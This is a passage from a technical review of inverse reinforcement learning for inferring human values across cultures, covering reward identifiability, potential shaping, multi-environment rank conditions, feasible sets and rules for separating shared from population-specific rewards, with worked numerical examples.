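Other versions sort demonstrations into groups. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a version that uses a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows any number of groups and adds a new one when the existing groups fit a trajectory poorly. The algorithm alternates between updating the rewards and the group memberships until both stop changing. Only trajectories in the same group share a reward. In the FLAIR paper, Chen and colleagues object that each reward is learned from only part of the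 data, which leaves it more open to the usual ambiguity.

### Many agents at once

The method that Tran and colleagues compared with separate fits is a weighted split of an unusual kind, because they apply it to behaviour first and to rewards afterwards. They choose a reference action $a_0$ and assume that the log-odds of every other action are a weighted sum of $k$ patterns that all agents share:

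$$\log\frac{\pi_i(a\mid s)}{\pi_i(a_0\mid s)}=\sum_{j=1}^{k}W_{ij}\,\phi_j(s,a).$$

The algorithm learns the patterns $\phi_j$ and each agent's weights $W_{ij}$ together from choices alone, without labels or a list of named values, so the patterns don't come with an interpretation. It then converts the patterns into rewards and combines these using the same weights. The conversion takes the most computation because it has to account for the long-term consequences of actions, so doing it once per pattern instead of once per agent saves a lot of time. Running time grew in proportion to $N^{0.21}$ for $N$ agents, so doubling the number of agents added only about 16 per cent. At 128 agents, the method was between 4 and 13 times faster than fitting each agent separately and recovering rewards in the same way. The fast conversion is an approximation, and the paper's mathematical guarantees apply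 to a slower, exact one.

Pooling works only if agents with informative preferences visit the relevant states. To show this, Tran and colleagues removed observations in certain states from the agents whose preferences were most informative about one particular pattern. As a control, they removed equally many observations without regard to preferences. The extra errors appeared mainly in the targeted pattern. The people observed in a situation must therefore differ in the relevant ways, however much data there is. For example, a thousand recordings of people who hate spicy food, made in a restaurant that serves only spicy food, would reveal little about what other customers want from the menu.

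They also ran a transfer test in the simulated recommender system. After learning the rewards, they made each agent's favourite genre scarcer, which forced the agents into situations they had rarely experienced. They then calculated how well a policy based on the learned reward would do. For every additional 10 percentage points of time spent in unfamiliar states, the two separately fitted methods lost about 17 points of return relative to the best possible policy. The pooled method showed no clear loss.

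These demonstrators match the method's assumptions slightly less closely than those in the other papers. The simulated agents' rewards had four underlying dimensions of preference, but the method assumes a small number of patterns in their choices, and planning can turn simple rewards into more complicated choices. Still, the environments were all synthetic, and the agents planned perfectly within the model. Tran and colleagues list validation on real behaviour as an open problem.

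The method would have trouble with cultures in particular because it assumes that a fixed average of the rewards in each state is the same for every agent. It makes this assumption to settle the one number per state that behaviour does not determine. If people in one culture enjoy being in a crowded market, whatever they do there, and people in another dislike it, the method cannot represent the difference.

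The assumption of a few common patterns also doesn't constrain the policies when there are only a few populations. Any two policies can be written exactly as combinations of two patterns, because each policy's own log-odds can serve as a pattern. A study that treats Japan and the United States as two agents and allows two patterns therefore gains nothing from the assumption. To benefit from pooling, it would have to treat individuals as the agents and then check whether their weights differ by country.

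## When does behaviour reveal even one population's reward?

The one number per state that behaviour leaves undetermined is how good people expect things to be from that state onwards. Someone may choose an action because they like it or because they like what it leads to, and watching them choose doesn't show which.

### Every reward that fits the behaviour

Take a maximum-entropy chooser, someone who follows the exponential rule, with a noise scale of 1. The $Q$ in that rule can be written as

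$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,a],\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{a}e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

$V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$, a smoothed version of the largest $Q$ available there. The denominator of the exponential rule is $e^{V(s)}$, so $\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. Substituting for $Q$ and rearranging gives

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,a].$$

With enough data, a researcher can estimate the policy $\pi$ and the transition probabilities inside the expectation, but not $V$. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that $V$ can be any function of the state. Putting any such function into the formula gives a reward under which people would behave exactly as observed, and no other rewards fit. The simplest choice, $V=0$, makes the reward equal to $\log\pi$, the same restatement of the policy that adversarial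 IRL produces.

All this assumes that the researcher knows the discount factor $\gamma$ and that people are right about the transition probabilities. If either assumption fails, the same behaviour has more possible explanations.

Noise in people's choices makes their reward easier to infer. A person who never errs reveals only which action is best, and any positive reward for that action, with zero for the others, would explain their choices. Someone who occasionally takes a worse action also reveals how much worse it is. This only works for actions that people sometimes take in situations they sometimes face. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the rewards of state-action pairs nobody visits are completely unconstrained, in addition to the freedom in $V$.

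### Potential shaping

Any two rewards that fit the same behaviour in the same environment differ by an amount of the form

$$\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[\Phi(s')\mid s,a],$$

where $\Phi$ is some function of the state. Adding such an amount to a reward is called potential shaping, and $\Phi$ is the potential. It raises the $Q$ of every action in state $s$ by the same $\Phi(s)$, so the choice probabilities stay as they were. The reason is easiest to see along a path, where the added amounts cancel:

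$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\Phi(s_t)-\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})\big]=\Phi(s_0).$$

Only the starting state matters to the total, and no action can change where a person started.

Researchers in two fields worked this out separately. In machine learning, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, shaping is the only addition to a reward that is guaranteed not to change which policy is best. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) showed that this holds even given certain kinds of knowledge about the transitions. In econometrics, Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out how much of the underlying structure choices over time leave undetermined. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits them with proving that shaping is essentially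 the only ambiguity in this model of choice, and Cao and colleagues with proving the corresponding result for maximum-entropy choosers.

A made-up village shows how much room this leaves. People there are in either good or bad standing with their neighbours. Each day a person shares a meal or keeps it. Sharing puts them in good standing the next day, and keeping puts them in bad standing. Group A shares in 20 per cent of choices whatever its standing, which is a log-odds of $\log(0.2/0.8)=-1.39$, and $\gamma=0.9$. Write $v$ for the extra value of good standing, $V(\text{good})-V(\text{bad})$. The formula for $r$ then gives

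$$r(\text{share})-r(\text{keep})=-1.39-0.9\,v.$$

The data contain no information about $v$. The last column of the table gives the fraction of choices in which the same people would share if their choices were secret and so could not affect their standing.

| Value of good standing, $v$ | Immediate reward of sharing over keeping | Interpretation | Sharing in public | Sharing in secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
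| 2 | −3.19 | Dislikes giving, wants the standing | 20% | 4% |
| 0 | −1.39 | Dislikes giving somewhat, indifferent to standing | 20% | 20% |
| −2 | +0.41 | Likes giving, dislikes the standing | 20% | 60% |

For the person in the bottom row, good standing may bring endless requests for help. We can't tell the three people apart by their public behaviour, just as we can't tell apart the two rewards that fit English driving.

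### The difference between two populations

Now suppose that two populations live in the same environment and have the same noise scale. Subtracting one reward from the other gives

$$r_A(s,a)-r_B(s,a)=\log\frac{\pi_A(a\mid s)}{\pi_B(a\mid s)}+D(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[D(s')\mid s,a],$$

with $D=V_A-V_B$. The first term comes from the data. Since $V_A$ and $V_B$ can both be anything, so can $D$. **The cultural difference is therefore known only up to an arbitrary shaping term**, and more data of the same kind won't shrink it.

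Suppose group B shares in 12 per cent of choices, a log-odds of −1.99. The gap between the groups is 0.61 before rounding, and the difference in how much they like sharing is

$$0.61-0.9\,(v_A-v_B).$$

If good standing is worth about 0.67 more to A than to B, the two groups like sharing to the same degree, and A shares more because it gains more from good standing. That may still be a difference in values, but it is about good standing rather than sharing. A researcher who set $V=0$ for both groups would report that A is more generous. One who allowed each group's $v$ to lie anywhere between −2 and 2 could say only that the difference lies between −2.99 and 4.21, so either group could be the more generous.

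Comparing two actions that lead to the same future avoids this problem. Their shaping terms are equal and cancel, so the log-odds give the difference in immediate reward. A responder's choice to accept or reject an offer in an anonymous, one-off ultimatum game nearly meets this condition, because the proposer can't identify the responder afterwards. This is a good reason to run anonymous experiments, but it doesn't help with driving or friendship, where almost everything people do affects what happens later.

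### When one group is more consistent than the other

With a noise scale of $\sigma$, the formula becomes

$$r(s,a)=\sigma\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,a].$$

In the easiest case, sharing has no later consequences, and the value of sharing over keeping is the noise scale $\sigma$ times the log-odds of sharing. With $\sigma=1$ for both groups, the values are −1.39 for A and −1.99 for B, a difference of 0.61. But if B's noise scale is 0.7 and A's is still 1, B's value is also $0.7\times(-1.99)=-1.39$, so B dislikes sharing as much as A does but acts on that dislike more consistently. If B's noise scale is 0.5, its value is −1.00, so B dislikes sharing less than A does even though it shares less often.

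As in the hierarchical model, choices alone can't separate $\sigma$ from the size of the rewards. Observing people in more environments doesn't help, since doubling both $\sigma$ and the rewards leaves the policy unchanged in every environment. The doubling also preserves the ratio between two rewards within one group, such as how much of their own money people would give up for a neighbour's gain, so comparing these ratios between cultures is safer than comparing raw weights. However, a group that gives up less money for its neighbours might care less about neighbours or more about money, and the ratio doesn't distinguish between the two.

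The meaning of a difference in $\sigma$ is also unclear. Rawat and Rust explain that machine-learning researchers usually treat the noise as a preference for varied behaviour, whereas economists attribute it to factors that people can see but the researcher can't. Kang proves that the two versions predict identical behaviour when their scales match. So a low noise scale in group B might mean that its members are more deliberate, or only that their unrecorded circumstances vary less.

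### Assuming the reward of a reference action

Economists usually remove the freedom in $V$ by assuming that they already know the reward of one action in every state. If the reference action in state $s$ is $a_s$ and its reward is zero, the formula (with $\sigma=1$) turns into

$$V(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,a_s]-\log\pi(a_s\mid s).$$

Each state gives one equation and one unknown, and because $\gamma$ is below 1, the system has exactly one solution. Once $V$ is known, every other reward follows.

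In the village, suppose keeping the meal is worth zero whether a person's standing is good or bad. The equations then give $V(\text{good})=V(\text{bad})$, so $v=0$, and A would share 20 per cent of the time in secret. A researcher could equally well assume that people care about their standing but not about the act of sharing. Then the immediate rewards of sharing and keeping must be equal, which requires $v=-1.54$, and A would share half the time in secret. Both assumptions fit the public behaviour perfectly.

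Kang calls the reference action a normalization, not a restriction, since it can accommodate any behaviour. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", since a wrong choice leads to wrong predictions when the environment changes. Both are right, but the second point matters more for comparing cultures. In Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the reference action was replacing the engine, and an engine has a price. There is no such price for what keeping a meal is worth in each of two cultures, so setting that value to zero in both assumes part of what the comparison was supposed to find out.

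Adversarial IRL instead tries to learn which part of the reward is shaping. According to Kang, it succeeds only if the reward depends on the state alone, actions have deterministic outcomes, the states are well connected and well covered by the data, and training reaches an exact equilibrium. If any of these conditions fails, the ambiguity returns. The reward in Multi-Strategy Reward Distillation, the additive split built on adversarial IRL, depends on actions as well as states, so the method has no protection against shaping.

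Other papers choose among equivalent rewards differently. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) states that its normalization picks one representative from the equivalence class. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows the class by favouring sparse or low-rank rewards, though people's values may not have such a simple structure.

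### Observing the same people in several environments

A better remedy is to watch the villagers when they can share in secret. If A then shares in 60 per cent of choices, $v$ must be −2. Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose the same reward produces behaviour in two environments. Each environment gives its own expression for that reward, and the two must be equal:

$$\log\pi_1(a\mid s)+V_1(s)-\gamma_1\mathbb E_1[V_1(s')]=\log\pi_2(a\mid s)+V_2(s)-\gamma_2\mathbb E_2[V_2(s')].$$

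This is a set of $|S|\,|A|$ equations for the $2|S|$ unknown values in $V_1$ and $V_2$. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes when they don't. One potential in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same wrong reward, which then explains the behaviour in both environments.

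Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition that a researcher can check. Let $T^i_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$, and $I$ the identity matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_{|A|}} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_{|A|}}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1.$$

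The rank counts how many of the equations are independent. There are $2|S|$ unknowns, but one always stays undetermined, because adding the same constant to every reward changes nobody's behaviour. So the two environments have to supply $2|S|-1$ independent equations. The village has two states, and sharing in public and in secret gives exactly the rank of 3 it needs. The matrix doesn't depend on what people choose, so a researcher who knows the environments can check the condition before collecting any data.

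The two environments may also be the same place with different discount factors. The condition is then that the differences between the actions' transition matrices, stacked vertically, have rank $|S|-1$. The village meets this condition too. Someone with A's rewards who cared nothing about the future would share in 4, 20 or 60 per cent of choices, depending on $v$, the same rates as when choosing in secret. To use this method, a researcher would have to know how patient people are and be confident that patient and impatient people want the same things.

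Cao and colleagues show that behaviour up to a known, fixed last round can also reveal a reward that doesn't change over time, provided that every state is reachable by a common time and that the actions lead to sufficiently varied mixtures of states. In the last round, good standing has no further use, so the choice between sharing and keeping depends only on the immediate reward.

In simulations the rank condition is easy to satisfy. Rolland and colleagues generated random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and all 100 pairs reached the required rank of 35. In a grid of 100 squares, changing the chance that a move went astray from 40 to 20 per cent was enough. But satisfying the condition doesn't make the reward easy to estimate. Suppose that in the second village half of all acts go unnoticed and leave the person's standing unchanged. The rank is still 3, but the three versions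 of A would share in 18, 20 and 23 per cent of choices. With 100 recorded choices, the standard error of such a percentage is about 4 points, so the three versions would be hard to tell apart. Cao and colleagues warn of this problem in general. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities can also make the rank look higher than it is, and Rolland and colleagues derive a safety margin for that case.

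How much behaviour reveals about a reward also depends on the environment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two environments in which a reward learned in the first works in both, but a reward learned in the second may fail in the first.

The bigger obstacle for cross-cultural work is that the theorem requires the same reward in both environments. Treating Japan and the United States as the two environments would therefore assume that Japanese and Americans have the same values. The data could at most count against that assumption. With enough actions, there are more equations than unknowns, so there may be no reward that fits both countries. In that case, either the values differ or the model of choice is wrong. Identifying a cultural difference requires observing each population in several environments.

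Games add a further complication because a player's environment includes the other players. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) points out that the rewards compatible with the players' behaviour sometimes don't settle whether a game is cooperative or zero-sum. In its method, the learning player can create different environments for the other player. An experimenter could do something similar by controlling how a partner responds, for instance in the ultimatum game.

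### Predicting behaviour without knowing the reward

Full identification is often impossible. Rolland and colleagues proved that if the state includes a variable that changes independently of people's actions and the rest of the state, the reward can't be fully identified, no matter how many environments we observe people in. For example, nobody can make it rain, so a bonus for every rainy day would not change anyone's choices, and we can't tell from those choices whether people enjoy rain. Almost any realistic model of daily life has a variable like this.

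But someone who only wants to predict behaviour doesn't need to know whether people enjoy rain. Rolland and colleagues give a separate condition for transfer. Let $M_{12}$ be the matrix above for the two observed environments, and let $M_{123}$ be its extension to a third. Every reward that fits the first two environments leads to the right behaviour in the third if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}(M_{123})=\operatorname{rank}(M_{12})+|S|.$$

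The third environment adds $|S|$ unknown values. If the condition holds, it also adds exactly $|S|$ new independent equations. These determine the new values but don't narrow down the reward, so watching people in the third environment would teach the researcher nothing more about what they want. If the condition fails, at least one reward that fits the first two environments leads to a worse policy in the third.

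Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent about. The agent couldn't control the wind, so the reward was never identifiable. Yet the reward they recovered from four experts, each observed under a different distribution of winds, produced the right behaviour under new winds. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the rank was 552, short of the 799 needed for identification, but the recovered reward still predicted behaviour in a much more volatile economy. The rank problem disappeared when they assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of three known features, which was true because they had built the firm that way. All the experts were simulated and followed the exponential rule. Rolland and colleagues accept that real people don't follow it exactly, though the results also hold for a wider class of noise rules.

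A reward can predict behaviour in a new setting because it is correct, or because every reward compatible with the observed behaviour gives the same prediction there. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that there are important classes of predictions that are the same under all compatible rewards. A successful transfer test is therefore more informative if the compatible rewards gave different predictions beforehand, as they do about sharing in secret.

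### Reporting the whole set of compatible rewards

Some researchers accept the ambiguity and work with the feasible set, the set of all rewards consistent with the data. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) observe that most existing algorithms pick an arbitrary member of this set and treat it as the truth. They recommend choosing the estimate with the smallest worst-case error. In the village, if $v$ may lie anywhere between −2 and 2, the immediate reward of sharing over keeping lies between −3.19 and 0.41. The safest single estimate is the midpoint, −1.39, which could be wrong by up to 1.80. They call this worst-case error the "uninformativeness" of the data for the task, and it is useful to report alongside the estimate. When the estimate has to be a complete reward function, the safest choice may lie outside the feasible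 set, so it may not explain the behaviour.

In their other paper, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) take a bounded part of the feasible set and compute its centroid, the mean of all the rewards in it. A policy's expected total reward is linear in the reward function, so the policy that does best for the centroid also does best on average over that part of the set. They derive a formula for the centroid, which makes it efficient to estimate from recorded behaviour.

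The centroid depends on the bounds, which are needed because the feasible set is infinitely large. If $v$ runs from −2 to 2, the centroid is $v=0$ and the predicted rate of secret sharing is 20 per cent. If it runs from 0 to 4, the centroid is $v=2$ and the prediction is 4 per cent. Lazzati and Metelli show that the obvious choice, treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, makes some policies more probable than others before any data arrive. They choose bounds that avoid favouring any policy. That is a sensible default for a robot that has to act, but it is not evidence about what people value. With the same range of $v$ for both villages, the centroids for A and B would differ by 0.61, as if the researcher had assumed $V=0$.

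Feasible sets can also combine evidence from several people. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, start from imperfect demonstrators and a stated limit on how far each one falls short of the best policy. The method keeps the rewards that no demonstrator's behaviour rules out. This set can only shrink as data arrive, and with sufficient coverage it can approximate the set that a perfect demonstrator would give, even if no actual demonstrator is close to perfect. The method assumes that all the demonstrators share one reward. That may be reasonable for people doing the same job, but across cultures the method would treat any difference in values as a lack of skill.

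## If each population's reward were known, would the shared part be settled?

Even if a researcher overcame all these difficulties and knew exactly what each population values, in comparable units, they still wouldn't know which part of those values is shared. That depends on what "shared" means, which behaviour can't settle.

In an additive split, any function $c(s,a)$ can move from the specific rewards to the shared one:

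$$R_k(s,a)=\big[R_{\text{shared}}(s,a)+c(s,a)\big]+\big[D_k(s,a)-c(s,a)\big].$$

Moving $c$ changes no population's reward, so every prediction about these populations stays the same and no experiment on them can detect the move. In this respect it is worse than potential shaping, which does change the reward, so observing people in a new environment can expose the error.

The differences between populations do not depend on $c$, because $D_j-D_k=R_j-R_k$. A researcher who knows the rewards can therefore calculate exactly how much more one population values something than another does, but needs an extra rule to determine how much of the value each population assigns is common to all of them.

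### Mean, median and common core

Suppose populations A, B and C value helping a stranger at 1, 2 and 6, and not helping at 0. Minimizing the sum of the squares of the specific parts makes the shared value the mean, 3, where the squares add up to 4 + 1 + 9 = 14. Minimizing the sum of their absolute sizes instead makes it the median, 2, where they add up to 1 + 0 + 4 = 5, compared with 6 at the mean. A researcher could also count as shared only the amount that every population has, a "common core", which is the minimum, 1.

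| Rule | Shared value | A's specific part | B's specific part | C's specific part | Shared value after adding a population at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared penalty (mean) | 3 | −2 | −1 | +3 | 4 |
| Absolute penalty (median) | 2 | −1 | 0 | +4 | 4 by convention |
| Common core (minimum) | 1 | 0 | +1 | +5 | 1 |

The results in B's column lead to three different conclusions about its culture, even though B's members behave identically in all three cases. By the mean, B's culture makes people less helpful than humans in general. By the median, B has no cultural component, and by the common core, its culture makes people more helpful.

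The answer also depends on which populations are in the study. Adding a fourth population at 7 raises the mean to 4, so A's cultural component goes from −2 to −3 although nobody in A has changed. The absolute penalty no longer gives a unique answer, because the absolute sizes of the specific parts add up to 10 for any shared value from 2 to 6, and 4 is just the conventional midpoint. The minimum stays at 1. Adding populations can lower the minimum but never raise it, and a single population that cared nothing for helping would bring it to zero.

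The choice of rule does matter for predicting an unstudied population. From A, B and C alone, the three rules would predict that a new population values helping at 3, 2 or 1. If the new population resembles the old ones, the mean is the natural guess for keeping squared errors small, and the median for keeping absolute errors small. A developer who wants a shared component to save data can therefore choose the rule that predicts best. But a value that predicts a new population well isn't necessarily one that people everywhere have in common.

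### What existing methods count as shared

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) fit an additive split to people's choices between chatbot responses, with a specific part for each person instead of each country. They put squared penalties on both the shared and specific parts, and the penalty on the shared part pulls it from the mean towards zero. With the penalty strengths they chose for real data (0.01 on the shared part and 10 on the specific parts), the shared value of helping would be 2.997. With equal strengths it would be 1.5.

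They applied the method to two datasets that record who made each choice. PRISM has 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and Community Alignment has 15,000 from five. For Community Alignment, they fitted the model to a sample of 200 people who had made many choices in English. Removing everyone's specific part changed prediction accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The method can find strong individual preferences when they exist. On artificial data with conflicting users, a user's own reward predicted their choices about 40 percentage points more accurately than another user's reward did, but on the real data this advantage was about zero.

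These results don't show that people everywhere want the same things from a chatbot. Eldagla and colleagues say they can't rule out weaker preferences or ones their model represents badly, and they didn't fit a specific part for each country. The shared reward from PRISM also predicted choices in Community Alignment worse than the off-the-shelf reward model they started from. What participants in one dataset had in common was therefore a poor guide to choices in the other, though the datasets differ in more than their participants.

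MSRD, the additive split designed for robots, is harder to classify because its printed formula doesn't seem to match its description. The penalty is printed as $\lVert\tilde R_i(s,a)\rVert_2$, without a square. Since a reward is a single number, this norm is its absolute value, so as printed the shared part is a median, at least if the penalty is too weak to distort the total rewards. However, Chen and colleagues call the penalty "L2-regularization", which usually means a squared penalty and would give a mean.

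The shared value of helping is a weighted median, because the penalty is an average over the states and actions that each group's policy visits. If A, B and C choose by the exponential rule with a noise scale of 1, and helping has no later consequences, they help on 73, 88 and 99.8 per cent of occasions. If all three meet strangers in need equally often, the weighted median is 2. If C's members meet them twice as often, C's weight is 2.00 against a combined 1.61 for the other two, and the method reports a shared value of 6 merely because C's members have more opportunities to help.

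Statisticians have studied the same issue in regression, where they estimate an effect in several groups and want to separate a common effect from each group's deviation. *Regression modeling on stratified data with the lasso* (2015) penalises the absolute size of both. For group effects $b_1,\dots,b_K$, the common effect is the $b$ that minimises

$$|b|+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tau_k\,|b_k-b|,$$

where $\tau_k$ sets how strongly the method penalises group $k$'s deviation relative to the common effect. For A, B and C with the same $\tau$, the common effect is 0 if $\tau$ is below a third, 1 if it is between a third and 1, and 2 if it is above 1. With the fourth population and $\tau=1$, the extra pull towards zero breaks the tie at 2 instead of 4.

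The penalties can also differ between groups. *Joint estimation of K related regression models with simple L_1-norm penalties* (2014) notes that each set of penalty ratios "identifies" a particular common effect, and that one choice of ratios treats a single group as the reference. A large enough penalty on C's deviation makes the common effect 6. C then has no cultural component, and A and B count as departures from it.

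### Rewriting the list of values

A weighted split has no separate shared reward for $c$ to move into, but the list of values can change. Suppose that A and B now divide money with another person. A values its own gain plus 0.5 times the other person's gain, and B values its own gain plus the whole of the other person's gain. Writing $x$ for own gain and $y$ for the other's,

$$R_A=x+0.5y,\qquad R_B=x+y.$$

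With the list "own gain, other's gain", the weights are (1, 0.5) for A and (1, 1) for B. The two populations care equally about their own gain, and B cares twice as much as A about the other person's gain.

The same rewards can also be written in terms of joint gain, $x+y$, and the other's gain:

$$R_A=(x+y)-0.5y,\qquad R_B=(x+y)+0\cdot y.$$

The weights are now (1, −0.5) and (1, 0). On this account, both populations care equally about the total, but A begrudges the other person's share of it.

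Every choice is the same under both lists. Suppose each population can either keep 10 and give nothing, or keep 6 and give 6. In the first list, A scores these options 10 and 9, and B scores them 10 and 12. In the second list, A scores the equal division $12-0.5\times 6=9$, and the other three scores are also unchanged. A therefore keeps the 10 and B divides equally under either list. But a researcher using the first list would report that self-interest is shared and concern for others varies, while a researcher using the second would report that concern for the total is shared and resentment varies.

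Requiring weights that are at least zero and add up to one excludes the second list, which needs a negative weight, but it still allows the list "own gain, joint gain", with weights of (0.5, 0.5) for A and (0, 1) for B. On that list, B has no self-interest apart from its share of the total, and the populations don't agree on the weight of either value. The requirement can also make a model less accurate. Eldagla and colleagues compared it with unrestricted weights on artificial users, some of whom liked what others disliked. With a single value on the list, the restricted model was right 51 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing, and the unrestricted model 89 per cent. The restricted model needed a second value to reach similar accuracy.

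An invertible matrix can turn one list into another without changing the rewards, as long as its inverse is applied to the weights. Eldagla and colleagues therefore don't interpret individual entries in their list. They report only complete rewards, such as the shared reward and each person's total, which don't depend on how the list is written. The shared reward still depends on the penalty, however, because adding $c$ to the shared reward and subtracting $c$ from everyone's specific part leaves each person's total unchanged.

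Concern for others can make rewards even harder to identify when researchers must also infer what the others want. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) analyses agents who may care about one another's rewards as well as their own. In its setting, the reward of an agent who cares only about itself can be identified up to a constant. If the agent cares about others, its reward may be identifiable only up to a shift that varies from state to state, because changes in the other agents' rewards can offset that shift.

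### Assumptions that settle the split, and what they cost

**Zero-mean deviations.** The simplest assumption is that the specific parts average to zero, which makes the shared part the mean. This always gives an answer, but it may not describe any population. If two populations value a custom at +5 and −5, its shared value is zero, the same as if both were indifferent to it. The researcher also has to decide whether to weight countries or people equally. If C has ten times as many members as A or B, the mean value of helping is 3 by country and 5.25 by person.

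A researcher may instead assume sparsity, meaning that populations differ in only a few respects. This is plausible if most populations agree exactly on most things, but it works badly if they all differ slightly on everything. Sparsity also doesn't always determine which list of values to use. A and B differ in one weight, by 0.5, whether the list is "own gain, other's gain" or "joint gain, other's gain", so sparsity doesn't determine whether they share self-interest or concern for the total.

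In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) use sparsity to define "shared" differently. They want to remove biases, such as favoring long answers, from models trained on people's preferences. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of only some of the hidden factors behind a response, and that different people use different factors. If one person uses factors 1 to 4 and another uses 3 to 5, the shared factors are 3 and 4. They prove that the shared factors are identifiable if people's weights vary enough. Their experiments don't test this result, because they cover only the easier case in which the researcher has a measure of the bias.

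This definition covers what people care about, but not how much or even in which direction. Helping is a shared factor for populations that value it at 1, 2 and 6, and it would still be one if a fourth population valued it at −3. The theorem also recovers the shared factors only up to an invertible transformation. If own gain and the other's gain were both shared, the method could return them as joint gain and the other's gain. The weights must also vary in as many independent directions as there are factors, and a study of four countries can't provide that variation if it treats each country as one person.

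Labelling each value separately in advance does settle which values are on the list. With the labels in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, the algorithm can't replace "other's gain" with "joint gain". The paper argues that people's weights can be compared only if people nearly agree on what the values mean. That seems right, but it means the comparison assumes this agreement and can't discover it. Somebody also has to choose the labels, and a list with "joint gain" on it would lead to a different account of what is shared.

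Its rule that weights add up to one also changes which weights the populations share. A's weights of (1, 0.5) become (0.67, 0.33), and B's (1, 1) become (0.5, 0.5). The two populations no longer have the same weight on their own gain, although the ratio between each population's weights hasn't changed.

**A known part of the reward.** The last option is to know one of the two parts already. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study one person who does many tasks. The person's reward in task $t$ is

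$$Y_t=\theta_\star+R_t,$$

where $\theta_\star$ contains the preferences that the person brings to every task, such as courtesy to pedestrians, and $R_t$ is the reward for the task itself, such as parking the car. The learner knows $R_t$ and wants to find $\theta_\star$.

If the learner can design the tasks, it can find $\theta_\star$ by binary search. In each state the person either stays there or leaves for a reference state worth zero, and stays only if $\theta_\star(s)+R_t(s)$ is at least zero. Suppose $\theta_\star(s)$ is 0.3 and the learner starts with a range of −1 to 1. With a task reward of 0 the person stays, so $\theta_\star(s)$ is at least 0. With −0.5 the person leaves, so it is at most 0.5. With −0.25 the person stays, so it is at least 0.25. Ten demonstrations narrow the range to a width of about 0.002 for every state at once. The number of demonstrations needed for an error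 of $\epsilon$ therefore grows only as $\log(1/\epsilon)$, however many states there are.

This guarantee doesn't hold if the learner can't choose the tasks, because the same task could come up forever. Amin and colleagues instead bound the number of times the learner acts badly enough for the person to step in with a demonstration. Their algorithm keeps a region of possible values for $\theta_\star$, acts as if the region's centre were the true value, and uses each correction to remove part of the region. With $d$ unknown values, it makes at most on the order of $d^2\log(d/\epsilon)$ mistakes, even if it never finds $\theta_\star$.

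Chen and colleagues object that full knowledge of the task reward is unrealistic in most applications. An experimenter who pays people could come closer to it by varying the payment for helping until people are indifferent. This would separate a person's preference for helping from the task reward, but it wouldn't separate the preferences all humans share from those specific to a culture. Even if it worked perfectly in three populations, the researcher would have the numbers 1, 2 and 6 and still not know what the populations share. To find the cultural part by subtraction, the researcher would already have to know the shared part.

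### Averaging rewards or intersecting them

All the penalties give a value in the middle of the populations. Another approach is to intersect the populations' feasible sets, which leaves only the rewards compatible with every population's behaviour.

Intersecting the sets of rewards that each demonstrator's behaviour allows works very well if there is one reward. Kim and colleagues simulated people crossing a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one of them. They measured how far the best possible behaviour fell short of optimal under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043 when they intersected the sets, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 when they fitted one reward to all the data. The combined data mostly show people missing shortcuts, whereas intersecting the sets lets each demonstrator rule out some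 rewards that the others allow.

If values differ, averaging them and intersecting their ranges measure different things. Suppose the data place the value of helping between 0 and 3 for population A, between 1 and 4 for B, and between 5 and 8 for C. The average of the midpoints is 3.5, which is outside the ranges of both A and C. The intersection for A and B is 1 to 3, and for all three it is empty. An empty intersection shows that the populations disagree, provided that the model of choice is right, but an average can't show this because it exists whether or not they agree.

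Unless Kim and colleagues add further conditions, the intersection can include a reward that gives everything the same value. Two populations with no shared preferences would both have this reward in their sets, so a non-empty intersection does not by itself show that they have anything in common.

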